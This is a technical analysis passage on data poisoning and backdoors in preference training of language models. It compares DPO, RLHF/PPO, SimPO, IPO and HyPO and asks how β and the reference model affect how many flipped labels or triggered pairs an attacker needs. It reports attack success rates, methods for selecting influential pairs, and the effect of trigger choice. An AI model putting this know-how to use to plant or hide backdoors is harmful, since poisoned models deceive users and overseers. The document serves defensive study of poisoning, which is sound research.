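But the RLHF bound also grows with distance. It depends on the length of ω, the reward weights that make the target optimal, and the paper's appendix shows how to find such weights. When the reward and the policy use the same features, ω is β(θ_tgt − θ_ref), with length βD. Without clean data, κ is then (D − t)² / (βD)², which levels off at 1/β² as D increases.

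That is still a large advantage on paper. At β = 0.1 and D = 10, with λ = 1 for both methods, four pairs are enough to attack RLHF, against 292 for DPO. But λ penalises the reward weights in RLHF and the policy's movement in DPO. Substituting ω = β(θ − θ_ref) turns the DPO loss into the RLHF reward-model loss with a penalty of λ/β² instead of λ, so at β = 0.1 the comparison gives DPO a penalty 100 times as strong. If a developer scaled the penalties to match, the two methods would learn the same policy from the same data, and an attack on either would need the same number of pairs.

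Clean data weaken the result further. With 100 clean pairs and the same settings, κ is about 0.26, which guarantees only that an attack on DPO takes at least a quarter as many pairs as one on RLHF. With 10,000 clean pairs, κ exceeds 1 only when D is above 2,000, where a single pair's log-ratio difference could reach 4,000 nats. Because κ compares a minimum with a maximum, a value below 1 leaves open which method is harder to attack. Some arguments that RLHF is harder to attack concern responses missing from the training data.

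### Distance matters when honest labels oppose the target

The claim that distant targets require more poisoned data still partly holds. The bound subtracts n to cover the case where every clean pair helps the attacker, but in a realistic attack on refusals, many clean pairs would work against the attacker.

Suppose λ = 0 and the target contradicts every honest label. In the balance equation, an honest pair whose label is contradicted by a margin of size u contributes −u σ(u) to the sum. Each poisoned pair can contribute at most 0.278, so the attacker needs at least u σ(u) / 0.278 poisoned pairs for each honest one.

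For example, suppose the honest labels favour a refusal over a harmful answer. The reference model gives the harmful answer once in 10,000 times, and the attacker wants it to be as likely as the refusal. This requires a shift of 9.2 nats, so u is 9.2β. The table compares an attacker who can only add labels to the same pair with one who can choose any feature difference.

| β | Poisoned labels per honest label, same pair | Poisoned pairs per honest pair, free choice |
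|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,999 | 33 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 16 |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 2.4 |

β is back, and stronger anchoring again makes the attack more expensive. The cost also rises with distance. On the same pair it grows exponentially with the shift in nats, because each poisoned label loses weight as the model fits it. An attacker with a free choice avoids this by adding milder comparisons, whose margins stay near 1.28, and the cost then grows only about linearly. At β = 0.1 the choice of pair hardly matters, since the original pair's margin is already close to the ideal.

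These figures also show that the number of pairs an attacker must add grows linearly with the size of the original dataset when the clean labels contradict the target, but not in general. Yang and colleagues summarise the earlier theorems as showing that linear growth is required, but only the upper bound grows linearly, and the lower bound falls as clean data accumulate.

In plain DPO, a distant target is harder to reach because the honest data counteracts the attack, and β sets how strongly each honest label does so. A trigger avoids this effect because its feature is active only when the prompt contains the secret phrase and the response complies, so the feature is zero in every honest pair.

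### Flipping labels instead of adding pairs

Yang and colleagues study label flips, where the dataset fixes the feature differences, for the same log-linear DPO and quadratic penalty. Their analysis starts from an exact result about how one flip changes the gradient.

Let o be +1 or −1 according to which response the label favours, let Δ now be the feature difference between the two responses in a fixed order, and let z = oβ(θ − θ_ref) · Δ. The pair's gradient before and after the flip is

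before: −oβ σ(−z) Δ, after: +oβ σ(z) Δ

Because σ(z) + σ(−z) = 1, subtracting the first from the second leaves

change = oβΔ

Flipping a label changes the gradient by the same amount, βΔ, at every stage of training. If the original label contributes with weight w, the flipped label contributes in the opposite direction with weight 1 − w, and the two weights sum to one. Early in training, half of the change comes from removing the original label's contribution and half from adding the flipped label's. Once the model has thoroughly learned the flipped label, nearly all of the change comes from removing the original label's contribution.

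The reference model appears only inside z, so it cancels, and a safer reference doesn't reduce the effect of a flip. But it can change the total effect the flips must have. Let g be the gradient of the clean loss at the target, which measures how strongly the honest data and the penalty would push a model away from there. To make training end at the target, the attacker must find flips whose changes to the gradient add up to −g.

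Each change has length at most 2β, so at least ‖g‖ / (2β) flips are needed. Yang and colleagues observe that, for a fixed g, a smaller β weakens each flip and so may require more of them. But g also changes with β, because the honest pairs' gradients carry the same factor of β. The observation therefore need not contradict Pathmanathan and colleagues' finding that lower values of β made models more vulnerable.

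A case with 1,000 identical honest pairs shows both effects. Suppose each has a feature difference of length 2, and the target again lies 9.2 nats away, which is a parameter distance of 4.6. The number of flips needed is

1000 σ(9.2β) + 4.6 λ / 2β

Without the penalty, the attack takes about 715 flips at β = 0.1 and practically all 1,000 at β = 1, the same shares as for labels on a single pair. The factors of β cancel, so these counts differ only because the honest labels have more weight when the anchoring is strong. Setting λ to 1 adds 23 flips at β = 0.1 but only 2.3 at β = 1. The fixed-g reasoning describes this added term, which is small here. Even so, at β = 1 it raises the requirement slightly above the 1,000 available, so no set of flips reaches the target. In Nika and colleagues' model, an attacker who can add pairs never faces this limit.

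### Direction as well as distance

A target close to the clean model usually has a smaller g, but it isn't necessarily easier to reach by flipping labels, because the available changes must also point in the right direction. Deciding whether any set of flips can reach the target is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently, though some cases may be easy.

Yang and colleagues derive conditions, any one of which rules out a successful attack with K flips. One depends on how nearly parallel the flips' changes to the gradient are. If the changes are all perpendicular to each other, K flips of equal strength B move the gradient by only B√K, whereas parallel changes move it by BK. A hundred flips therefore have about ten times the effect in a dataset of near-identical comparisons that they have in one where the changes are perpendicular. An attacker targeting a behaviour that many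 pairs bear on, such as refusal in a safety dataset, is closer to the parallel case. If none of the conditions holds, an attack may still be impossible.

The guarantee that the right flips bring the trained model to the target again depends on the quadratic penalty. If the flips leave a gradient of length ε at the target, training ends within ε/m of it, where m here measures how sharply the loss curves. The penalty keeps m at or above λ. In plain DPO the curvature can be close to zero in some directions, so even a small remaining gradient may leave the trained model far from its target.

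Yang and colleagues tested whether two search methods can find suitable flips. For their experiments on real data, they took comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, computed features with DistilBERT, a small frozen language model, and trained a log-linear policy on those features. In one test they chose 7 of 50 pairs at random, defined the target policy as the result of flipping those 7, and had each method search for them. Both methods found all 7. After retraining, the distance between the clean and attacked policies was about 0.224, which is about 19 times the distance between the attacked and target policies in the dataset's other runs.

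This confirms that flips chosen by the gradient calculation change the trained policy. It doesn't test whether more distant targets require more flips, because every target was constructed to be reachable with a preset number of flips. The runs on real preferences all used β = 1, and the paper reports no comparison across values of β or reference models.

Part of this result also holds for neural networks. Flipping a label changes the gradient by β times the difference between the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities. The reference still cancels because its probabilities don't depend on the parameters being trained, but the change now varies as the network learns. An attacker can still calculate the change at a chosen target and find flips that make the gradient zero there. However, a network's loss has many points where the gradient is zero, so training may stop at a different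 one. The log-linear case is also easier for defenders, who can calculate before training how much damage each possible flip could do. The defences in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) start from this calculation.

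## What happens to poisoning when the anchor is strengthened, weakened or removed?

The theorems so far concern simplified policies at the end of training, whereas developers train neural networks and stop early. Few researchers have changed the strength of the anchor in a real language model while keeping the attack the same, and their results are mixed. Lowering β made one DPO model easier to poison, but removing the reference model from the loss did not.

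### Lowering β

Pathmanathan and colleagues ran the most direct test of β in DPO. They trained Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B on the harmlessness portion of the Anthropic dialogue dataset (42,537 pairs) after flipping the labels on a fraction of the pairs, with or without adding a trigger. A reward model trained on clean data then rated each model's answers to 200 test prompts with and without the trigger. The difference between the two ratings is the poison score, which is near zero if the trigger has no effect.

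The test of β used Llama 2 7B, with triggered flips on 4% and 5% of the pairs. At both rates, the attack grew stronger as β fell. This would be expected if the anchor limits poisoning, but the test covered only one base model and one kind of attack.

The test probably shows how fast DPO learns the poisoned labels more than how strongly it would eventually learn them, because no clean labels contradict the poisoned ones on triggered prompts. Training for more epochs, or passes through the data, had a similar effect to lowering β. With 4% of the pairs flipped at random and β at 0.1, the poison score for Llama 2 rose from 0.41 after two epochs to 3.02 after five. A developer who raises β and then trains for longer may therefore end up no better protected against poisoning.

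The effect of a lower β on poisoning also depends on the optimiser. Pathmanathan and colleagues used RMSprop, an adaptive optimiser, so lowering β did not shrink their update steps proportionally. Under plain gradient descent, the effect could be smaller or even reversed.

β should play a different part in an attack without a trigger, where honest labels on similar prompts oppose the poisoned ones. If the poisoned labels are in the minority, the two-response arithmetic predicts that a lower β would help the defender. Pathmanathan and colleagues did run such attacks, and found that flipping the most influential 25% of the pairs did about as much damage as flipping a random 50%. But their test of β covered only the triggered attack, so this prediction remains open.

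Researchers disagree on how to read β. *The Viscosity of Logic* (2026) sweeps it in DPO to see how a model's capabilities change, and treats a larger β as more pressure from the preference data, the opposite of the usual reading. Each reading can hold over a different range of β, since in Kruzhilov's analysis drift first rises and then falls as β increases. *The Viscosity of Logic* also found that two runs that reached the same final β by different paths produced measurably different models, so the final β alone doesn't determine how far a model has moved.

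Most newer work on poisoned preferences does not vary β. *TPO* (2026) flips between 10% and 40% of the labels and compares several robust variants of DPO, with β set to 0.1 for every method. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* adds a different anchor, a quadratic penalty on the parameters.

Poisoned data can still easily redirect recent models trained with ordinary DPO, at least towards a narrow target. In *DPOison-VL*, Jian and Yang (2026) attacked models that answer questions about images. After they flipped the labels on 2% of the preference pairs, a 2-billion-parameter Qwen3 model called red traffic lights green in 98.5% of new test images, compared with 1% after clean training. It still identified green lights correctly 97% of the time. Another attack, which left every label correct but made barely visible changes to some training images, worked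 about as well, at 98%. Both attacks succeeded even though the loss included a reference model that could tell red from green.

### DPO compared with PPO

Pathmanathan and colleagues report in their abstract that triggered attacks on PPO-based RLHF need at least 4% of the data, while 0.5% is enough to poison DPO. This eightfold difference doesn't isolate the effect of PPO's explicit KL penalty, because the experiments behind the two figures differ in several other ways.

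The 0.5% figure is for pairs the attacker selected for their influence. The table gives poison scores after five epochs of DPO at β = 0.1, for both selected and randomly picked pairs.

| Base model | 0.5%, random | 0.5%, selected | 4%, random | 4%, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.08 | 2.46 | 3.02 | 5.55 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.14 | 1.62 | 3.01 | 6.22 |
| Gemma 7B | −0.12 | 2.49 | 5.25 | 5.98 |

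Random flips at 0.5% had almost no effect, with scores between −0.2 and 0.35 across all three models and every number of epochs. Selected flips at 0.5% had nearly as much effect as random flips at 4% on Llama 2, but only about half as much on Mistral and Gemma.

Selecting pairs also requires knowledge that many attackers lack. Pathmanathan and colleagues ranked the pairs by the margins of a model they had already trained with DPO on the clean data. The rankings did not carry over well between base models. Among the top 0.5% of pairs, Mistral and Gemma shared 22%, and Llama 2 shared almost none with either. An outside annotator who doesn't know which model the developer will train is closer to choosing pairs at random.

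The figure for RLHF comes from Rando and Tramèr, and it too depends on the set-up. They poisoned the same dataset and trained 7- and 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 models with one epoch of PPO. At both sizes the backdoor appeared once 5% of the data was poisoned. With two epochs, 3% was enough, though the backdoor was weaker than at 5%. An attack restricted to prompts about murder also succeeded at 3%, but it generalised poorly to other harmful topics. The DPO runs in the table lasted five epochs, so some of the apparent difference between the methods may come from training length.

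Selecting pairs helped much less in RLHF. Rando and Tramèr tried poisoning the conversations with the widest gap between a clean reward model's scores for the harmless and harmful responses. They then measured the poisoned reward model's accuracy, meaning how often it still scored the harmless response higher when the trigger was present. At 4% poisoning, accuracy was 29% with selected pairs and 30% with random ones. At 3%, selection helped the attacker, cutting accuracy to 29% instead of 38%. At 0.5%, it weakened the attack, leaving accuracy at 49% instead of 42.5%. With DPO on Llama 2, selection helped at every rate from 0.5% upwards.

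The KL penalty can't explain this difference between the methods, because the figures above describe the reward model, which developers train without a KL penalty before reinforcement learning begins. Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that splitting the process into two stages makes RLHF harder to attack efficiently. The two papers also ranked pairs by different scores, one from a DPO model and the other from a reward model, which might account for some of the gap.

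The fairest comparison of PPO and DPO is in an appendix to Pathmanathan and colleagues' paper. They flipped a random 10% of the pairs, added the trigger, and set β to 0.1 for both methods. For PPO, they trained the reward model for one epoch and ran reinforcement learning for another. They trained DPO for two epochs. The two methods ended up about equally poisoned. They also report that random triggered flips succeed against both methods at around 4–5%. Since 10% is well above that threshold, the comparison could have missed a modest difference at lower rates, but it shows no sign of an eightfold one.

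PPO has defences besides its KL penalty. The attacker can choose the responses used to train the reward model, but the model being aligned generates its own responses during reinforcement learning. A poisoned reward can reinforce a harmful answer only if the model produces one, which a well-behaved model rarely does. Rando and Tramèr suggest that a higher poisoning rate helps the attack partly because more prompts in the PPO stage then contain the trigger, giving the model more chances to produce the rewarded behaviour. In DPO, the harmful text is already in the dataset, and training raises its probability directly.

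Rando and Tramèr also added a supervised loss on ordinary pretraining text, which further limits how much the model changes. They tuned the KL coefficient to prevent degenerate text and did not test the attack at different values. Their experiments show that RLHF with a KL penalty can resist small amounts of poison, but not how much of that resistance comes from the penalty.

### Losses without a reference model

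If the anchor does protect DPO, removing the reference model should make poisoning easier. Developers have reasons unrelated to security for removing it. The standard implementation of DPO runs a second model on every pair, which takes memory and time. DPO also scores a response by its log-ratio, while generation depends only on the trained model's own probabilities. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) reports that a DPO model gave the preferred response a lower average log-probability than the rejected one in almost half of the training pairs it ordered correctly by log-ratio.

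Meng and colleagues regard this as a defect. For a poisoned pair it is a safeguard, because DPO can fit the label while the model remains more likely to refuse than to comply. Their replacement, Simple Preference Optimization (SimPO), removes the discrepancy by scoring each response by its average log-probability per token:

L = −log σ( (β/|y_w|) log π(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) log π(y_l|x) − γ )

Here |y| is the number of tokens in a response and γ is a target margin. The loss trains the model to make the preferred response more probable per token than the rejected one, by a gap that depends on γ. β no longer multiplies a reference-model term, so it only scales the reward. Meng and colleagues recommend values of 2 to 2.5 for β and 0.5 to 1.5 for γ. Without the division by length, their models produced long, repetitive text.

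ORPO, another method without a reference model, combines a comparison with plain imitation:

L = −log p(y_w|x) − λ log σ( log[ p(y_w|x) / (1 − p(y_w|x)) ] − log[ p(y_l|x) / (1 − p(y_l|x)) ] )

In this formula, p is the exponential of the average log-probability per token, and λ weights the comparison. The first term trains the model to copy the preferred response, as supervised fine-tuning would. On a poisoned pair, this term trains the model to copy the harmful answer, and its effect doesn't weaken once the model ranks the pair as labelled.

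SimPO and ORPO both look easier to poison than DPO. Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *POISONBENCH*, tested SimPO but not ORPO. Their benchmark covers 22 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, most of which they trained only with DPO. One type of attack poisons 3% of the preference pairs so that the model mentions a chosen company, politician or political topic when the prompt contains a trigger. The other poisons 5% of the pairs so that the model's answers become less helpful, truthful, honest or obedient to instructions when the prompt contains a trigger.

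Without the trigger, the poisoned models generally looked normal, differing from cleanly trained ones by less than two percentage points. With the trigger, the average success of the first attack ranged from under 1% for Yi-1.5-9B to 82% for Qwen-1.5-14B, and larger models were not consistently safer. All of these models were trained with the same loss and the same poisoned data, so susceptibility clearly depends heavily on the starting model.

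Fu and colleagues then compared five losses on one base model, Llama-2-7B, using the Anthropic data. The table's success columns show how far a quality score fell when the trigger was present, compared with a cleanly trained model. The last column shows how much the helpfulness score changed, in either direction, without the trigger.

| Loss | Reference model in the loss? | Success against helpfulness | Success against harmlessness | Helpfulness change without trigger |
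|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | yes | 37.2 | 22.7 | 12.3 |
| IPO | yes | 29.5 | 15.9 | 21.4 |
| rDPO | yes | 37.7 | 19.4 | 8.9 |
| SimPO | no | 32.9 | 22.2 | 8.5 |
| SLiC-HF | no | 37.3 | 19.6 | 9.0 |

Removing the reference model did not make this model more vulnerable. SimPO was slightly harder to poison than DPO on both measures. SLiC-HF, which trains the model to separate the likelihoods of the two responses by a fixed margin and to imitate the preferred one, was as easy to poison as DPO on helpfulness and slightly harder on harmlessness. Like ORPO, SLiC-HF combines comparison with imitation, so its results are the closest available evidence of how ORPO would behave.

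rDPO is the loss from *Provably Robust DPO*, which corrects for random label noise at a known rate. Fu and colleagues describe it as more vulnerable, but that is true only for helpfulness, and only by half a point. Its average over both attacks is slightly better than DPO's. It's unsurprising that it helps little, since labels that are nearly all wrong on triggered prompts and nearly all right elsewhere look nothing like random noise.

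IPO had the lowest success rates, which fits its finite limit on how far a unanimous label can move the model. Fu and colleagues suggest that reduced overfitting also contributed. Two details make the result less impressive. Without the trigger, helpfulness changed by 21 points under IPO, far more than under any other loss. The score ignores direction, but if helpfulness fell, much of the damage also occurred on ordinary prompts. Success is also measured as the drop in helpfulness from a clean model trained in the same way, so a loss that teaches less helpfulness leaves less for the attack to remove.

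The comparison uses one base model and one setting per loss, which isn't enough to rank the losses. IPO's protection depends on τ and DPO's on β, so a different choice of either could reverse their order. Apart from IPO, the averages over both attacks lie between 27.6 and 30.0, a spread that another random seed might produce. The comparison is still evidence against the idea that DPO's reference model protects strongly against poisoning and that removing it would leave the model exposed.

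The choice of trigger affected the attack's success much more than the choice of loss did. In the attack that made Llama-3-8B mention Tesla, the success rate was 5.6% when the trigger was a common conversational question and 96.6% when it was an out-of-place word.

### Why removing the reference model changed so little

In DPO's gradient, the reference model affects only the weight on each pair, not the direction of the update. At the start of training, every pair has the same weight, however improbable the preferred response is under the reference model.

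Suppose the reference model makes the refusal in a poisoned pair 10,000 times as likely as the harmful answer, and both are 200 tokens long. Under DPO at β = 0.1, the pair's weight falls from 0.5 to 0.28 by the time the model being trained makes the two answers equally likely. Under SimPO with β = 2 and γ = 1, it falls from 0.75 to 0.73. The reference model therefore restrains DPO in a way that SimPO lacks, but the effect is weak over this range, and a short run may end before it matters. SimPO also multiplies its gradient by β/|y|, which is 0.01 here, while DPO multiplies its gradient by β, which is 0.1. An adaptive optimiser such as AdamW, which Fu and colleagues used, removes most of that difference.

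Another result from Fu and colleagues suggests that the brake had little effect even in DPO. They varied the share of poisoned pairs from 0.01% to 5% and found that the logarithm of how often a model mentioned the target rose roughly linearly with that share. For Llama-3-8B and Tesla, each extra percentage point of poison multiplied the frequency by about four. If each poisoned pair adds a similar amount to the logarithm, its weight can't have shrunk much. The fit was looser for some other targets, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

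A model trained without a reference term in its loss still starts from the fine-tuned model that would have served as the reference, and a run with few or small updates can't move far from it. Fu and colleagues trained for a single epoch and used LoRA, which adjusts only small low-rank matrices added to the network and so further restricts how the model can change.

Meng and colleagues found that SimPO models trained on clean data stay fairly close to their starting point. They credit a small learning rate, varied training data and the tendency of language models to learn new things without forgetting old ones. They measured divergence from the starting model on preferred responses from a held-out set, so they could have missed drift in the responses the model itself generates. Raising β reduced the divergence for both SimPO and DPO, though more sharply for DPO. Anchoring can't explain the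 reduction in SimPO, which doesn't use a reference model. A larger β also makes the loss level off sooner, which presumably explains some of β's effect in DPO too.

Çağatan and Akgün (2025) give a more formal account in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*. They derive SimPO from an objective that rewards entropy, or variety in the model's output, instead of penalising KL divergence, then add length normalisation and a target margin as practical fixes. Maximising entropy is equivalent to minimising the KL divergence from a uniform distribution. SimPO therefore resembles DPO with a reference that assigns every possible text the same probability, so refusals are no more likely than any other text. They suggest that the fixed dataset and the target margin partly make up for the missing reference model.

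Supervised fine-tuning is the extreme case, with no reference term and no rejected response. When Fu and colleagues moved the first attack to that stage, average success rose from 3.6% to 86.4% on Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, and from 42.5% to 95.3% on Llama-3-8B. The missing anchor may not explain the whole increase, because the training task also changed from ranking responses to copying them. Rando and Tramèr found the reverse for their own attack. Poisoning only the supervised stage did not produce a backdoor that worked on unseen prompts and topics, even with 5% or 10% of the data poisoned, while PPO with its KL penalty did. Training a model to copy responses seems to work well for planting a brand name but poorly for planting a general disposition to comply.

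### The KL penalty in reinforcement learning

A reference model may matter more when the model trains on its own responses, because reinforcement learning lets it search beyond a fixed dataset for anything that the reward model overrates. Çağatan and Akgün tested this on clean data, training Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, every model trained with an entropy bonus instead of a KL penalty soon began to exploit the reward model, while training with the KL penalty remained stable.

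Cutting the learning rate to a tenth of that stabilised the smallest and largest models, but the middle one still failed at a twentieth. The entropy bonus was not the reason for the stability, since the 1-billion-parameter model did about as well with the bonus set to zero. A lower learning rate could therefore replace the reference model only some of the time, though these were single runs and the middle model's odd result may be chance.

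This suggests that a KL penalty would also help against a poisoned reward, but the one direct test found little benefit. *Hail to the Thief* (2025) studies poisoning in GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several responses to the same prompt, when training is decentralised among participants who need not trust one another. The attack works by getting other participants to train on poisoned responses. The paper notes that a heavily weighted KL penalty is the obvious defence, but weights of 0.01 and 0.1 gave minimal protection, and the penalty hampered learning even without an attack.

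The size of the penalty may explain this. In the earlier example, the penalty for making a rare harmful answer common was 0.85 units of reward at β = 0.1, and it would be a tenth of that at β = 0.01. If a poisoned response gets one unit more reward than the alternatives, producing it still gives the model a higher net reward. GRPO rescales rewards, so these figures are only a rough guide. The experiment doesn't show whether a much larger β would stop the attack, or whether the model would then learn anything useful.

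Some developers are dropping the KL penalty. *Hail to the Thief* leaves it out of its main experiments, citing other 2025 papers which found that it does not improve learning, and noting that it requires memory for a second model. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, also train without an explicit KL penalty. Their method adjusts the reward to allow for errors up to a chosen size, and uses KL only to measure how far the model has drifted. On a separate, more reliable reward model, it reached a peak score of 1.43, compared with 1.27 for ordinary GRPO. They designed it for the errors of an unpoisoned reward model, and an attacker who reverses the reward on triggered prompts could easily exceed the size of error it allows for.

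### What a strong anchor costs

Raising β as a precaution has a drawback, because the anchor also holds back the changes that preference training is supposed to make. *GAW-PO* (2026) trained DPO at seven values of β between 0.002 and 0.2, all at the same learning rate. Average benchmark performance peaked near 0.02, well below the customary 0.1, and collapsed at lower values. A developer tuning only for benchmarks would therefore choose a weaker anchor than usual, but would have reason not to go far below 0.02.

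The best value of β depends on the starting model. Meng and colleagues found that a smaller β improved results on AlpacaEval 2, a test of open-ended answers, when they started from a Mistral model they had fine-tuned themselves. When they started from Meta's instruction-tuned Llama 3, a β as large as 10 did better. They suggest that holding a model close to a weak reference brings little benefit. If so, strong anchoring would sacrifice the least performance for developers who already have a good, safe reference model, who also have the most to lose from poisoning.

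Switching to a loss that is harder to poison can also lower output quality. IPO was the hardest loss to poison in Fu and colleagues' comparison, but it scored 3 to 7 points below DPO on AlpacaEval 2 in all four of Meng and colleagues' settings. SimPO, which has no reference model, scored 4 to 6 points above DPO, ran about 20% faster and used about 10% less memory. Developers therefore have good reason to remove the reference model, and little to prompt them to check whether doing so makes poisoning easier.

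*GAW-PO* could strengthen the incentive to use a low β. It weights tokens differently in the loss, and its performance kept improving as β fell to values at which ordinary DPO broke down. Developers who set β too low now soon see their benchmark scores drop, but with a method like this they would lose that warning. The only poisoning test that varied β in DPO found that lower values made models more vulnerable.

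## Why can a DPO model drift far from its reference model?

DPO's loss is computed only on the responses in the dataset, whereas reverse KL from the reference model depends on what the trained model generates. A model can therefore fit the preference data well while most of its output is text that was not in the dataset.

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. The dataset compares A with B but never includes C. The table shows a model moving most of its probability to C.

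| Response | In the data? | Reference probability | New probability | Log-ratio | Contribution to reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | about 0.5 | 0.05 | −2.3 | −0.1 |
| B | yes | about 0.5 | 0.05 | −2.3 | −0.1 |
| C | no | 0.000001 | 0.9 | 13.7 | 12.3 |

A and B have the same log-ratio, so the margin is zero, as it was before training, and the DPO loss is unchanged. The reverse KL is now about 12 nats. RLHF at β = 0.1 would subtract 1.2 from the model's net reward for this shift, but DPO doesn't penalize it.

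The margin determines the odds of A against B but not their combined probability. Raising β doesn't help, because β multiplies a difference of zero. IPO's loss depends on the same difference, so its limit of 1/(2τ) nats doesn't prevent this drift either. Forward KL, which averages over the reference model's responses, is only 2.3 nats here, so a developer who measured drift on existing text would miss most of it.

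Under the same assumptions as their proof of infinite log-ratio differences, Fisch and colleagues also show that, for any β, a model minimises the DPO loss if it gives every rejected response a probability of zero and every preferred response any probability above zero. Such a model could give the preferred responses a total probability of one in a billion and put the rest on text outside the data.

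### Coverage

Whether unseen responses can cause this much trouble depends on coverage, meaning how well the training responses represent what the trained model may produce. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the training responses come from the reference model. Its strongest condition, global coverage, requires a constant C_glo such that no model can make any response more than C_glo times as likely as the reference does. Since a model could put all its probability on one response, the reference must give every response a probability of at least 1/C_glo. In the example, C_glo is a million.

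Song and colleagues prove that without global coverage, some models that fit the data almost perfectly have infinite reverse KL. The proof also uses three responses, A, B and C, but the reference model gives C zero probability. It starts with the best possible model and lowers the implicit reward for A and for B by the same small amount δ. The model still predicts every comparison correctly, but the probabilities of A and B shrink by a factor of e^(−δ/β), and C receives the probability they lose. With δ = 0.1, C ends up with 10% of the probability at β = 1 and 63% at β = 0.1. This happens even though all the labels are honest. Song and colleagues prove a similar result for IPO.

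A softmax language model never gives a response zero probability, so its reverse KL stays finite, at or below log C_glo. This bound is too loose to be of much practical use. If the reference gives each token of a 100-token response a probability of 1 in 1,000, log C_glo is at least 691 nats.

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) give another explanation in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*. They start from the RLHF objective but sum the KL penalty only over responses in the dataset. The usual derivation still gives the DPO loss, so the loss is the same whether the penalty covers all responses or only those in the dataset.

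A full KL penalty is lowest when the model matches the reference, but the restricted penalty is lowest when the model gives each response in the data 1/e, or about 37%, of its reference probability. In the three-response example, the restricted penalty falls from zero to −0.23 even though the model has moved away from the reference. Pipano and colleagues prove that if some unseen response has at least as high a reward as those in the data, every solution of the restricted problem cuts each response in the data to 1/e of its reference probability or less.

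Although the solutions these results describe exist, training may not reach them. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) raise this objection to Song and colleagues' construction in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*.

### The limit on drift in RLHF

RLHF does penalise moves like the one to C. Song and colleagues prove that if the reward model's scores always lie between −R′ and R′, the model that maximises the RLHF objective satisfies

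KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ 2R′ / β

They derive the bound from the formula for the optimal model, but there is a shorter route. The reference model pays no KL penalty, so its value under the objective is simply its average reward. The trained model must do at least as well:

E_π[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≥ E_ref[r]

Rearranging gives KL ≤ (E_π[r] − E_ref[r]) / β. Both averages lie between −R′ and R′, so the KL is at most 2R′/β. This bound also holds for a partly optimised model, provided that it does no worse on the objective than the reference.

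The bound doesn't depend on the rewards being accurate, so it is the same for a poisoned reward model that scores harmful answers higher as for a clean one, as long as the scores stay in the range. With R′ = 1 and β = 0.1, the limit is 20 nats. Song and colleagues also prove that RLHF performs well under a weaker coverage condition than DPO needs, but that result assumes accurate rewards, so it may not hold when the data is poisoned.

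A limit of 20 nats is still loose. A model that always gives an answer the reference gives once in 10,000 times is only 9.2 nats from the reference, so the limit doesn't rule out a successful attack.

The bound also depends on the reward being capped. Song and colleagues concede that RLHF would fail as DPO does if the reward model could give C an unlimited score. They consider this unrealistic because developers routinely clip or normalise rewards during reinforcement learning. DPO's implicit reward, β times a log-ratio, has no such cap, and the loss never computes it for responses outside the data.

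### Adding a penalty on the model's own responses

Song and colleagues propose Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO), which keeps DPO's loss on the preference pairs and adds λ times the reverse KL between the model and its reference. HyPO estimates this KL from fresh responses that the model generates during training, which need no labels or reward model. To compare HyPO with DPO, they trained Pythia models for one epoch to summarise Reddit posts, with β at 0.05 and three random seeds.

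| Model size | Method | Drift (nats) | Win rate judged by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | DPO | 44.9 | 42.2% |
| 1.4 billion | HyPO | 27.1 | 46.4% |
| 2.8 billion | DPO | 69.0 | 44.4% |
| 2.8 billion | HyPO | 49.0 | 50.5% |

A drift of 69 nats means that a typical summary from the larger DPO model was about 10³⁰ times as likely under that model as under its reference. The summaries had at most 53 tokens, so the drift was at least 1.3 nats per token. HyPO reduced drift by 40% for the smaller model and 29% for the larger one, and its summaries also won more comparisons. When Song and colleagues trained the larger model for five epochs, HyPO again stayed closer to the reference. HyPO's main drawback is that it is slower, because the model has to generate text during training. A run took four to five hours, compared with one to two for DPO.

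All of these runs used clean data, so they show that DPO drifts a long way without an attacker and that a penalty on the model's own responses reduces the drift, but they don't show that HyPO resists poison. The penalty's weight, λ, was only 0.0001. Suppose a poisoned pair favours a harmful answer that the reference gives once in 10,000 times. Making that answer as likely as the refusal lowers the DPO loss on the pair by about 0.2 at β = 0.05, while the added penalty is 0.0004. A developer would need a much larger λ to stop the attack, and Song and colleagues don't report how well a model trained with one would perform.

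In *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) also control reverse KL with unlabelled responses, but they replace DPO's loss for pairs whose two responses are about equally likely under the reference model. For these pairs, they test small random changes to the model and favour those that make the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely. DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the two, so training can make both less likely.

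### Likelihood displacement

Preferred responses can become less likely even as training reduces the loss. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. Usually the rejected responses become less likely too, and the probability moves to other responses. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) tracked the combined probability of the preferred and rejected responses during DPO training and found that it declined gradually.

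Part of the explanation is arithmetic. Suppose each response has its own adjustable score, which a softmax turns into a probability. A DPO step raises the preferred response's score, lowers the rejected one's by the same amount, and leaves the other scores unchanged. In the three-response example, this would make C less likely, because raising the score of one of two equally likely responses adds more to the softmax denominator than lowering the other's subtracts. Plain gradient descent therefore wouldn't reach the solution in the table, which supports Gopalan and colleagues' objection.

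The outcome differs if the preferred response starts out much less likely than the rejected one, as in a typical poisoned pair. Suppose the reference model gives a particular refusal a probability of 0.5 and the harmful answer 0.0001, with other refusals sharing the rest. By the time training has made the harmful answer as likely as the first refusal, each has a probability of about 1.4%, and the other refusals together have 97%. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) likewise concludes that displaced probability tends to flow to outputs that were already likely. This displacement helps the defender for a while, but with further training the harmful answer would still become the most likely response.

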